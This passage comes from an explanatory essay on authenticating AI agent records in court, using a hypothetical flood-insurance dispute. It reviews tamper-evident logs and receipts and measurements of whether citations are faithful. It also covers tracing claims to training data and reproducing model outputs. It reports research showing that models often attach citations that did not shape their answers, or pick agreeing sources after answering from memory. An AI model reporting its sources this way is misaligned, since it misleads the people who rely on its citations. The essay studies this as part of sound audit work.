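Several people have since proposed versions for AI agents. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, adapts the architecture to signed records of what an agent "was recorded as doing", which leaves open whether the record is correct. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) covers decisions to let an agent use a tool, including the identity of the decision maker, the tool, the result and the time. Both are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which have no official standing. Sahu (2026), in *Agent Action Receipts*, names at least half a dozen overlapping drafts and acknowledges that neither chaining nor signing such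 records is new. The field has not agreed on a format, so a court expert in 2027 may have to learn a different one for every supplier.

### A flight recorder for agents

Bindschaedler and colleagues built and measured a complete system for agents that take thousands of actions over hours or days. For each action, their recorder stores what the model proposed, which safety rules the software applied, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed as a result. It also stores hashes of the sources the agent had retrieved, the software versions, and any other agent that requested the action. The details go into separate encrypted storage, and the log contains only hashes and basic information such as the time and the tool's name.

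In the main tests, the recorder built a hash tree after every 100 events, combined its root with the previous one, and prepared the result for a public blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain and no single operator can secretly rewrite. The design assumes that an attacker takes over the agent's computer at some point and then tries to edit, delete or reorder entries, or to show different people different histories. It protects entries written before the takeover but does not guarantee that later ones are true.

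The overhead is small. Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Roughly one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the software was preparing a blockchain transaction. At the fees the researchers assumed, publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on one of the cheaper networks built on Ethereum. They tested mostly synthetic activity, and their check against real agents covered only 38 events. Even if the true overhead were a hundred times higher, people waiting for an AI research report would not notice it.

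With the full system, the test verifier detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history. A perfect score is expected when standard cryptography is tested against planted changes. The differences between the layers are more useful. The chain detected changes to every entry except the last, the tree covered the last entry as well, and only the public root exposed a forked history.

The recorder has no dedicated field for the full prompt or the final answer, because it is meant to reconstruct harmful actions. The dispute in the flood case is about a sentence, so the insurer's supplier would have to add both fields.

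The researchers argue that only a public blockchain spares the parties from agreeing in advance on whom to trust. This is an advantage for two companies in different countries with no common authority. It matters less in court, where a judge can decide afterwards whether a timestamping authority was trustworthy. The researchers did not test their system against a timestamping authority.

*TrustRAG* (2026) uses blockchains to protect documents rather than actions. It hashes the documents a search returns, checks the hashes against records on the chain, and stops if they don't match. The reader gets a proof package with the answer. This suits a collection registered in advance, such as an insurer's own policy documents, but not a county page the assistant retrieves for the first time.

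### Receipts from outside the operator

In all these designs except TrustRAG's document checks, the party that runs the software records its own conduct. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol, Sello, in which each service that an agent calls signs a receipt for the call. The receipt contains the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's customer can read it, and submits it to a public transparency log. The customer later collects the receipts and compares them with the operator's account.

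Sello assumes a much stronger adversary than the flight recorder does, one who controls the agent and all the operator's computers from the start. It also assumes that the adversary lacks the services' signing keys and that at least one service is honest. On a laptop, a service took a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, the customer took 0.28 milliseconds to check it, and the receipt was 467 bytes. Figuera used a stand-in for the public log, so these times exclude network delays.

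A county receipt for the page with the date would be excellent evidence, because the county has no stake in the claim. The insurer would produce the saved page, and the expert would confirm that its hash matched the receipt. But the county would have to install the software, and Figuera puts current adoption at zero. A service also needs the agent's authorisation token to know whose key to use for encryption, and Figuera does not discuss the fact that public web pages don't ask visitors for one. Paid services are better candidates, since a commercial flood-data company already identifies its customers and might charge for receipts.

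In this dispute, Sello also protects the insurer rather than the homeowner. The insurer is the customer and can read the receipts, but the homeowner would have to get them through the court. The public log would help her a little. Anyone who has the token can work out which entries relate to it, so her expert could check whether the insurer had left out any receipts.

Chat records already appear in court, as in United States v. Rinderknecht, where an affidavit cited the defendant's questions to ChatGPT as evidence of his intent. Ordinary chat histories are unreliable evidence because users can edit a question, ask for a new answer or delete a conversation. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the signing between the user and the company that runs the chatbot. An edited question or regenerated answer starts a new branch and leaves the old one in place. A hash tree combines all the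 branches and conversations in an account, and both sides sign its root. For an exchange with 21 kilobytes of text, the security data increased storage by 0.9%.

If a handler asks six times and keeps only the answer she likes, the jointly signed root still covers all six. Neither the insurer nor the supplier could rewrite the record alone. They could do it together, and a supplier has some reason to please a customer. An outside timestamp on the root would remove that risk for anything they had already signed.

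### Where signed records fail

A false entry can carry a valid signature. Birkholz and colleagues say that registering a statement only proves that the issuer produced it. If the supplier's software logged the county's address but fetched an old copy from its own cache, every hash, signature and timestamp would still be valid. They would also be valid if an engineer typed the entry by hand before the software computed the root. Secure hardware can provide some evidence that a known program wrote the log, but the usual defence is to have records from two parties who would not both lie.

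Omission is harder to detect than alteration because there is nothing to compare. The Agent Flight Recorder paper lists completeness as something the system does not attempt. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace, and the log alone cannot reveal an event that somebody suppressed before the recorder sealed its batch. Birkholz and colleagues also accept that issuers can register some statements and withhold others. They advise people to reject any statement that lacks a receipt. This works for software packages, but it doesn't help a homeowner who doesn't know what the insurer is withholding.

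Entries also go missing by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which a log silently lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did. A gap therefore doesn't prove bad faith, but a supplier should number its events before they reach the log, and count them.

The owner's best check on omissions is a record outside the log. If the supplier charges for each question, the insurer's April invoice shows how many the handler asked about this address, or at least how many she asked that day. The company that runs the model may also have its own record of requests. If an expert finds six charges but only one logged run, the discrepancy is worth raising in cross-examination.

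An operator can also keep two logs. Suppose the supplier prepared one version with the date page and one without, and had both timestamped on 14 April. Each would be internally consistent and have a genuine token, and the supplier could later produce whichever it needed. A private timestamp offers no protection against this, which is the best argument for publishing the root somewhere that other people watch. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving public log can also show different versions to different clients, and say that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

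As a partial remedy, VCT has a user's devices exchange the roots they have received, and two conflicting roots signed by the company prove that it presented different versions of the log. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft for website certificates, instead has outside parties check the log's operation and add their own signatures. Neither measure guarantees that a search of the log returns every matching receipt. As Figuera points out, a log that holds twenty matching receipts can return ten, and all ten will pass every check.

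Keys can be lost or stolen. A supplier that loses its signing key can't sign anything new, but its old signatures remain valid as long as people still have the public key. A customer who loses the key that decrypts his Sello receipts can never read them again. Theft is worse, because a thief can sign false entries and date them before the theft. Figuera proposes ignoring the date in a receipt and using the time the public log added it, which the thief can't control. Once the service reports the theft, people reject receipts that the log added after the reported moment, but forgeries logged between the theft and that moment still get through.

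A supplier that regrets an entry could also falsely claim that somebody had stolen its key, much as a guilty person can call a real recording a deepfake. The entry would be hard to disown this way if an outside timestamp showed that it existed well before the supposed theft.

Finally, a log that nobody can alter is a problem when the law requires personal data to be deleted, and the flood log contains a lot of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event's details with its own key, so the operator can destroy the key and leave the hashes in place. But the software calculates these keys from a master key for the batch, so an operator who destroys only the event's key can calculate it again. Whether destroying keys counts as erasure under European data protection law is unsettled, and the researchers do not claim that it does. The remaining hashes can also reveal personal data. Anyone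 with a list of the county's addresses can hash each one and look for a match, unless the software added a random number to each address before hashing it and later deleted the number.

Whichever method the operator uses to delete an entry, the log can still show that an event took place on 14 April at a certain position in the sequence, but nobody can show what the event was. An insurer that exports the entries for a disputed claim before deletion should also keep the hashes that prove those entries belong to the log.

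### Old signatures

Digital signatures become weaker evidence with age even if nobody steals a key. An expired certificate is mostly a minor problem, because a timestamp from before the expiry resolves it for a log, as it does for Content Credentials. It is more serious if the signature method stops being secure. Most signatures today, including the Ed25519 signatures in Sello, depend on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Someone with such a machine could calculate the supplier's secret key from its public key, then sign a false log and backdate it to April 2026. An old signature would then prove nothing unless other evidence showed that it had existed before the method failed.

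The American standards agency NIST published replacement methods in 2024. Its draft transition plan, IR 8547, would disallow the vulnerable methods after 2035.

An Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes, while a signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA, the main replacement, is 2,420 bytes. The Merkle Tree Certificates draft gives this growth as one reason to redesign website certificates. It is also a good reason to sign one root for a whole day of a retrieval log instead of signing every entry.

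Hashes are less vulnerable to quantum computers than signatures are, because no known quantum method breaks SHA-256 in the same way. If the supplier published its April root in several places that other people copied, the root would still be good evidence even after its signatures could be forged. A supplier can also renew an old log by having it timestamped again with a newer method while the old signatures are still secure. The new timestamp shows that the log and its signatures existed before anyone could forge them.

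The flood claim will probably be over long before any of this matters, but it would matter for a pension decision, a medical record or a criminal conviction. British courts were still quashing Horizon convictions more than twenty years after the system's introduction.

### What European law presumes

An American court gives none of these records special weight. A hash and a signed certificate can spare the insurer a witness under Rules 902(13) and 902(14), but the insurer still has to explain the method. The European Union goes further. Its eIDAS Regulation of 2014 attaches legal presumptions to certain records if a "qualified" provider was involved, meaning one that a national authority has approved and supervises:

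- A qualified electronic seal, which is an organisation's equivalent of a personal signature, carries a presumption that the data are intact and that their stated origin is correct.
- A qualified timestamp carries a presumption that its date and time are accurate and that the data attached to it are intact.
- A qualified electronic ledger carries a presumption that its records are intact and in their true chronological order. The EU added this category in 2024.

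If the flood dispute had arisen in Vienna, and the supplier had sealed the log and obtained a qualified timestamp on 14 April, the owner would have to prove that the log was altered, instead of the insurer having to prove that it was not. The European presumptions cover only whether data have changed, who sealed them, and when, all of which a supervised provider can establish with well-understood methods. They put the burden on the owner, as does the English presumption that a computer was working properly, which did so much damage in the Horizon cases. But they are much narrower, because they do not cover whether the software that produced the data works.

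So if a Horizon shortfall record had a qualified seal, it would be presumed to come from the Post Office with its figures unaltered, but a sub-postmaster could still argue that the figures were wrong from the start. The date in the flood report could be challenged in the same way, even if the report were sealed.

Many of the newer designs are also not qualified. A ledger is qualified only if qualified providers create and manage it, so a root that the flight recorder writes to a public blockchain gets no presumption. A court cannot refuse to consider the blockchain record merely because it is electronic or unqualified, but the party relying on it has to prove what it shows, perhaps with an expert. A supplier with European customers would do better to buy the qualified timestamp as well.

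## Measuring whether a claim rests on its cited source

A timestamped log can prove that the county's date page was in the prompt when the assistant wrote its sentence. The insurer still has to show that the page supports the sentence and that it affected what the model wrote, and hashes and signatures don't help with either.

### Support and faithfulness

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) count a statement as supported if a reader would agree with it after adding "according to the cited webpages" in front. "According to the county's notice, the map took effect on 12 May 2024" passes if the notice gives that date, even if the county got the year wrong.

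Faithfulness concerns how the model came to write the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation: the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement.

A cited page can cause a claim without supporting it, as when a notice says 2026 and the assistant misreads it as 2024. A page can also support a claim it did not cause, as when the model learned the date in training and then picked a page that agreed. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalisation.

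### Counting supported statements

Researchers turn support into two percentages:

- citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ statements that need support
- citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations given

Suppose a report contains 8 statements that need support, and its citations fully support 6 of them. Citation recall is 6/8, or 75%. If 10 of the report's 12 citations support their statements, citation precision is 10/12, or 83%. Either number alone is easy to inflate. A system could get high recall by citing every page on the internet after every sentence, but its precision would be very low. It could also get perfect precision by correctly citing only one statement, which would leave recall at 1/8.

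The results depend on how the researcher divides the text. The flood sentence has two citations for the zone and one for the date, and none supports all of it. Liu and colleagues count such partial citations as correct if together they support the whole statement, so the sentence scores 100% on both recall and precision. If the notice said 2026, the sentence would score zero on both, although the zone is right. Splitting it into two claims would then give a fairer result, with a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 2/3.

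Even when a high percentage of individual statements are supported by their cited sources, many reports can still contain an unsupported one. If each of a report's 20 statements independently has a 95% chance of being supported, the chance that all 20 are is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise 95% while nearly two in three reports contained at least one unsupported statement.

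Assuming that errors are independent probably overstates how many answers contain an unsupported statement. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu et al., 2025) reports that about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, and that nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. If errors were independent, more than half of the answers could be fully supported only if a typical answer had fewer than two statements. Medical answers are usually longer than that, so the unsupported statements must cluster in some answers. This is good for the average user but not much use to a court, because a judge cannot tell from an average whether the flood report is fully supported.

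### How citations get attached

Most assistants cite while writing, and the model generates citation tags the same way it generates the words. Nothing in the process ensures that a tag points to the passage that influenced the claim.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, while it answered factual questions. They used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the outcome. They identified a group of components responsible for adding citations and found that these relied heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in the answer and the passage. If larger models work in a similar way, a page that names the owner's street could attract a citation whether or not it contains the date.

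Other software adds citations to a finished answer by searching a collection for documents that agree with it, which requires no access to the model. Wallat and colleagues describe such citations as unfaithful by design, since they cannot reflect how the model reached its answer. They can still be useful to a reader, but the search favors documents that agree with the answer. If the county had published two notices with different dates, a search for "12 May 2024" would return the one with that date.

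Automated checks of support work in much the same way. Software splits the answer into claims, identifies which ones need a source, collects the text of each cited page, and passes each claim and its cited page to a judge. The judge may be an entailment model, which is a small model trained to estimate whether one text follows from another, or a general language model with written instructions, usually called an AI grader.

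Unless instructed otherwise, a grader that already knows a claim is true may approve a citation that doesn't support it. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, therefore has its grader judge separately whether the original citation supports the claim and whether the claim is true. The grader can't use supplementary sources to make up for a bad citation, and it counts a source that covers only one component of the claim as partial support.

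### What the audits found

In early 2023 Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search tools: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Human annotators found an average citation recall of 51.5% and precision of 74.5%. Answers that people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers attributed this to tools that copied closely from web pages, which cited the pages accurately but often included material that didn't answer the question.

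Medical answers were no better supported two years later. Wu and colleagues tested seven models on 800 common medical questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and some sources contradicted the answer.

Newer models have improved at some parts of this task. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, in which every claim in a clinical answer needs an exact quotation that proves it without further reading. They gave 14 models the same retrieved sections of four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and asked 222 questions that the guidelines could answer. The best models met the standard for 72–78% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully proved only 37.1%.

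Most of the claims without full support were partly supported. When the researchers searched the sections each model had read for better quotations, the share of claims with full support rose to 85.1% for Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 92.7% for GPT-5.4. Opus 5 had mostly read the right evidence but quoted too little of it. A nurse relying on the quotations would notice a large difference between the two models, but little difference if she opened the guideline.

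The results are poorer for deep-research agents, which search the open web and write long reports. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff at the accounting firm PwC, tested 14 models on 130 research queries. For models from the leading companies, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported the facts attributed to them in only 39% to 77% of cases. A hurried claims handler who checked only that the link worked and the page was relevant would miss these errors.

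Onweller and colleagues also varied how much searching two of the models could do. As the limit rose from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of facts with support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the fall to information overload. Their software may have added to it, because it assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a report that cites once per paragraph fails more often than one that cites every sentence. Still, a supplier's claim that its agent read 150 pages gives the court no reason to think the citations are better.

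Other tests have produced much higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored 65% on citation quality. These tests differ in their questions, their grading rules and what they count as a citation. A party that quotes one accuracy figure should have to explain how the test counted partial support.

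#### Where the errors enter

In many research agents, some models search and summarise pages, others turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source systems on 20 research tasks and compared what each model wrote with what it had received. Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model.

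Summaries of single pages were fairly reliable, with mistakes in 0.9% of the sampled sentences for MS-Agent and 14.9% for TrajectoryKit. When AI-Q's search component summarised several pages at once, 62.0% of the sampled sentences contained mistakes. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. Roughly 31% of all the errors in those reports were statements that the model's inputs did not support, which can cost someone an insurance payment. The rest were missing or incomplete citations, which are an inconvenience.

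Some errors persisted into the final text. In one example, a search component invented a claim and the later models repeated it accurately, with its citation attached. A checker who compared the final sentence with the notes would have found a perfect match. In the flood case, the owner's expert therefore needs the county's page as the software received it, not the assistant's summary of it. Hirsch and colleagues took the source pages from the systems' own logs for a similar reason. Onweller and colleagues fetched each page again, so a page that had changed or begun to block visitors could count against the model.

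Telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.6% on a larger set of 50 tasks. The standard errors were between three and four points, so chance may account for part of the gain.

### How accurate the graders are

People checked the 2023 answers, but AI graders produced most of the later figures. Researchers test a grader by comparing its verdicts with human ones, often using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

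At best, automated graders agree well with human judges. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of search-based models, reports a grader's kappa of between 0.79 and 0.88 against the majority of three annotators, on 200 samples for each type of judgement. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports 0.82 against an expert who checked the citations in Chinese legal research reports. Hirsch and colleagues gave their grader a harder task, in which it had to classify errors as well as spot them. It matched the human verdict on 76% of 50 sentences, for a kappa of 0.62, while two people working separately reached 0.71.

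People also disagree about whether a source supports a claim, so no set of labels is a perfect standard. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators gave the same verdict on 87.8% of 49 claims. The AI graders agreed with one of these annotators on 80% to 90% of a larger sample. GPT-5.2, one of the graders, rejected 12 claims that the annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

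Some validation studies make the grader look better than it is. *GANDR* (2026), which checks citations in legal answers, used as its answer key only the 131 of 148 items on which two law-trained annotators agreed, which left out the hardest cases. The annotators also worked from the tool's own list of claims, so they could not catch any that the tool had dropped. The paper acknowledges this limit, which matters in law because a dropped claim might be the exception that decides the case.

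Even an accurate grader provides only weak evidence about a single sentence. If a report has 100 citations, of which 90 are good, a grader that is right 90% of the time on both good and bad citations will wrongly reject 9 good ones and correctly reject 9 bad ones. Half of its 18 rejections are mistakes, and it reports 82% support when the true figure is 90%. A lawyer could reasonably use the grader to decide which citations to read first. Offering its result as proof would give the court a second machine-generated claim to authenticate, when the judge could read a short source, such as a county notice, in a minute.

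### Testing whether the model used the source

Reading the notice can't settle whether the model used it. For that, somebody has to change what the model receives and run it again.

#### Planting text

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which Cohere had trained to give cited answers. From its answers to real search questions, they took a short phrase for which it had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added the phrase to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The phrase alone does not support the answer, so a model that relied on the content of its sources should not cite the altered document for it.

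When the phrase was planted in a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of the cases where it repeated the statement. The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. This is strong evidence that Command R+ often chose citations by matching words. But the paper's summary, that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, overstates the result, because the 57% is the rate at which the model cited documents containing a planted phrase, not the rate of unfaithful citations in its ordinary answers.

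#### Removing passages

Faizan and Alharthi removed one passage at a time to see which ones had shaped an answer. This can miss a source when another passage repeats the same fact, because the model simply uses the copy. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove passages in random combinations instead. Their method needs the model, the question, the retrieved text (usually divided into sentences) and the statement to explain:

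1. Keep or drop each retrieved sentence at random.
2. Calculate the probability, p, that the model would write the original statement from what remains. The model does not write a new answer.
3. Repeat this, for example 32 times, with different random selections.
4. Fit the formula log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where v₁ is 1 if the first sentence was present and 0 if it was not, and so on. The fitting method sets most of the weights to zero, because a few sentences usually explain a statement.

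Each weight, w, is the score of one retrieved sentence. Suppose the assistant would write "from 12 May 2024" with a probability of 0.90 when the county's notice is present and 0.10 when it is missing. Removing the notice lowers the log-odds from about 2.2 to −2.2, so the notice scores 4.4. If removing the engineer's letter lowers the probability only from 0.90 to 0.88, the letter scores 0.2.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. With 32 random selections, it predicted the effect of removing text at least as well as the alternatives, including one based on the model's attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word draws on the others. It also ranked malicious instructions hidden in the retrieved text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

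The method needs probabilities that the makers of the leading commercial models generally don't release. A low score is also ambiguous. If the probability of "2024" stays at 0.88 after the notice is removed, the model may have learned the date in training, or another page may have contained it.

#### Replacing the fact

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, resolve part of this ambiguity by changing the fact instead of deleting it. They find a value that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it everywhere in the passages with a false one, and ask again. If the model repeats the false value, it was using the passages, but if it gives the original value, which is no longer in its input, it must have taken that value from memory. For the flood report, the expert would change 2024 to 2021 in the saved notice and check which year the model gives.

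The test covered six open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters (learned numbers), with 800 factual questions for each. Of the claims it could classify, 1.2% to 15.7% came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. So a citation was almost no help in telling where a fact came from.

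Those rates depend on how absurd the false value is. One model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the researchers moved a date by two to five years, and 16.3% of the time when they moved it by more than a century. A model that rejects an absurd date may still have relied on the genuine passage, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to normal use. In about a quarter of its records, the largest model reported the false date, gave the one it remembered, and added that the source seemed wrong, which is a more useful answer for a claims handler.

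One model answered from memory more often when it could produce the value without any passages (13.2% of those claims) than when it couldn't (2.9%). The date of a county flood map is obscure, so the assistant probably took it from the notice. The risk of an answer from memory would be higher for a famous court ruling or a common drug dose.

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether existing tools could detect, without this rerun, when a model answered from memory. They scored each tool by how often it ranked an answer from memory above one from the passages, so guessing scores 0.5. Entailment models scored about 0.5 for every language model tested, and ContextCite scored 0.507 for the one model they tried it on. The best signal, which compared the model's predictions at the disputed word with and without the passages, averaged 0.79. This is still too weak to use, because at best fewer than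 half of its warnings were correct.

The paper attributes the failure of entailment checks to models answering from memory and picking citations that agree. That explanation fits everyday use, where the page and the model's memory usually match, but not the experiment, in which the researchers had removed the original value from every passage. For one model, none of the 35 cited passages contained the claimed value, yet the entailment model rated these claims slightly higher than the genuine ones. The experiment therefore reveals a cruder fault, that these checkers can miss a plain conflict between two dates, the kind of conflict at issue in the flood dispute.

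### Tracing an answer to training data

If the replacement test shows that the assistant remembered the date, the owner may ask where the assistant learned it. *TRAK* (2023) describes one method for finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact, a task it calls fact tracing.

The quickest approach is to look for matching text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for models whose training data is public. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, fetches the documents that contain them, and ranks those documents by how many words they share with the answer. It needs only the answer and an index of the training data, which makes the search fast even across trillions of words.

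A match shows that a text was in the training data, but not that it caused the answer. Thousands of documents contain "12 May 2024" for reasons unrelated to floods. Rewording also makes the source harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. It did well on very short fragments, but on longer ones it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did. Matches may also be rare where they are most useful. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced a model's answers to moral dilemmas, 86% of the matching text was in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decisions.

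Influence functions estimate a training example's causal effect on a model's output, meaning how the output would change if the example had counted for more or less in training. Calculating them requires the model's parameters and its training data. The only direct way to check an estimate is to train the model again without the example. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, that check took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single GPU.

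Different attribution methods can also point to different training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that somebody acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the desired claim. This resembles expert shopping in litigation, so a court should ask any party that offers such a result which other methods it tried. The owner in the flood case could not realistically run any of these methods, because the supplier is unlikely to hand over its training data and the cost would be too high for a modest insurance claim.

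### When the route to a claim matters

A citation only gives the reader a way to check a claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, points out that checking becomes an extra task for a reader who already has a convenient answer. It also raises the question of whether a source is adequate for the reader's purpose. Neither citation recall nor citation precision measures this, since an outdated county notice could fully support a sentence and still be inadequate for that purpose.

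If the handler opens the notice and it plainly gives the date, she doesn't need to know whether the model used it. People also reach conclusions first and find authority for them afterwards, and lawyers generally argue about whether the authority is any good. For a single fact in a source that anyone can open, it is enough that the source supports the claim, and the insurer would waste money on a faithfulness test.

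This doesn't work if the county has deleted its notice and nobody saved a copy. The assistant's sentence may then be the best remaining evidence of what the notice said, but it is useful only if the assistant took the date from the notice.

Conclusions drawn from many documents are harder to check. Suppose a health insurer's AI agent reads 60 studies, concludes that a treatment is unnecessary, and cites four. A doctor could confirm that the agent reported those four accurately and still not know how it used the other 56. She would have to read them all or find out which ones influenced the conclusion. If software makes the decision and no person reads the sources, the only reason for the decision is whatever caused the software's output.

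Faithfulness also matters for later cases. An assistant that answers from memory and then finds a page that agrees will be right until the county redraws its map. After that, it may give the old date with an official-looking citation. Evidence that a system often answers this way therefore counts against it under Rule 702's requirement that the method be reliably applied, even if the citation in the present case is sound.

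Suppose the assistant in the flood owner's case had also retrieved a county correction that moved the date to 2026, but left it out of the answer. The sentence containing "from 12 May 2024" could still score 100% for citation recall and precision, because both measures ignore sources that the answer doesn't cite. ContextCite should give the correction a negative weight, because the model is more likely to write that sentence when the correction is missing. But if the owner's lawyer has the retrieval log, he can find the correction by reading every passage in it, without needing the supplier's help to run the model.

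## Identifying the model and repeating its answer

An expert can run the removal and replacement tests only on the model that wrote the report. That model's name may appear in the flood log, but the supplier's software put it there. A signature proves only that somebody vouches for the record, as the blogger vrypan accepts in *verifiable ai inference* (2026).

The supplier may be mistaken about which model it provides, because many suppliers rent a model from another company, sometimes through a reseller. *KBF* (2026) points out that the price gap gives resellers a reason to substitute a budget model for a flagship one, and their customers can't see which model answered.

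A company can also serve the right model but run it incorrectly. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that some companies' versions of Kimi K2, an openly available Chinese model, were only 61–72% similar to a reference copy in how they used tools. They also describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the system from choosing the most likely words. Some people who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

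### What the model's name leaves out

A model is mainly a file of learned numbers, called its weights. AI companies often sell access under a short name that points to the newest version, and also offer dated names that always refer to the same version. If the supplier's software used the short name, the model behind the assistant could have changed in May without any change in the log. A provider can also store each weight with fewer digits to save money, which changes some answers. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), customers also can't verify the hidden prompt or the reasoning budget, which limits how much a model reasons before it answers.

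If the supplier added a standing instruction in May to prefer the later of two conflicting dates, the same model could give a different date from the same pages. The search index will also have changed by the time of a trial, so the best test skips the search and gives the April version of the model the exact prompt from the log, including the retrieved passages.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

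Asking the same model the same question again may not return the same words. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, but an operator can turn this off by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always take the most probable next word. Answers can still vary because computers round after each addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions, which can change between runs.

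Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1230 + 4, it gets 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. Real chips keep more digits, but a model does so many additions that small differences sometimes change which of two almost equally likely words comes next.

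*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, attributes the variation in answers to the number of requests a server handles together in a batch. That number depends on how busy the server is. The software splits up long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions. The wording of the flood report could therefore have depended slightly on how many other people were using the service at that moment. Many engineers had blamed the chips' processing cores for finishing in an unpredictable order, but batch size is a better explanation.

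The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with the temperature at zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other eight, both of which are correct.

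The engineers rewrote the software's main operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. The fixed software was slower in a separate test with a smaller model, where 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 on the first fixed version and 42 after one improvement. The engineers had not tried hard to make it fast. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same fix into SGLang, a widely used serving program. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports very little slowdown from its own version, according to Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026). *LLM-42* (2026) proposes serving answers normally, checking them afterwards and redoing any part that fails the check.

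Cankaya shows that a supplier may not need to change its software. He got results identical to the last bit on ordinary serving programs by fixing the type of chip, the software versions, the number format, the way several chips shared the work and the batch size. Of these settings, only the batch size normally changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. The exceptions to identical results were a few routines for compressed models that add numbers in whatever order the cores finish. He also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, which could help after the original chips are gone. He tested it mostly on parts of one small model.

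How much the variation matters depends on the task. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes repeating data-processing requests 50 times each. The wording differed in about 1% to 7% of cases, but an AI grader judged the meaning to be the same more than 99% of the time. Variation matters more for reasoning models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a tiny rounding difference early in their reasoning can lead to a different line of argument and affect accuracy. Variation probably matters even more for agents, because one changed word in a search query can bring back different pages.

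### Signed model files

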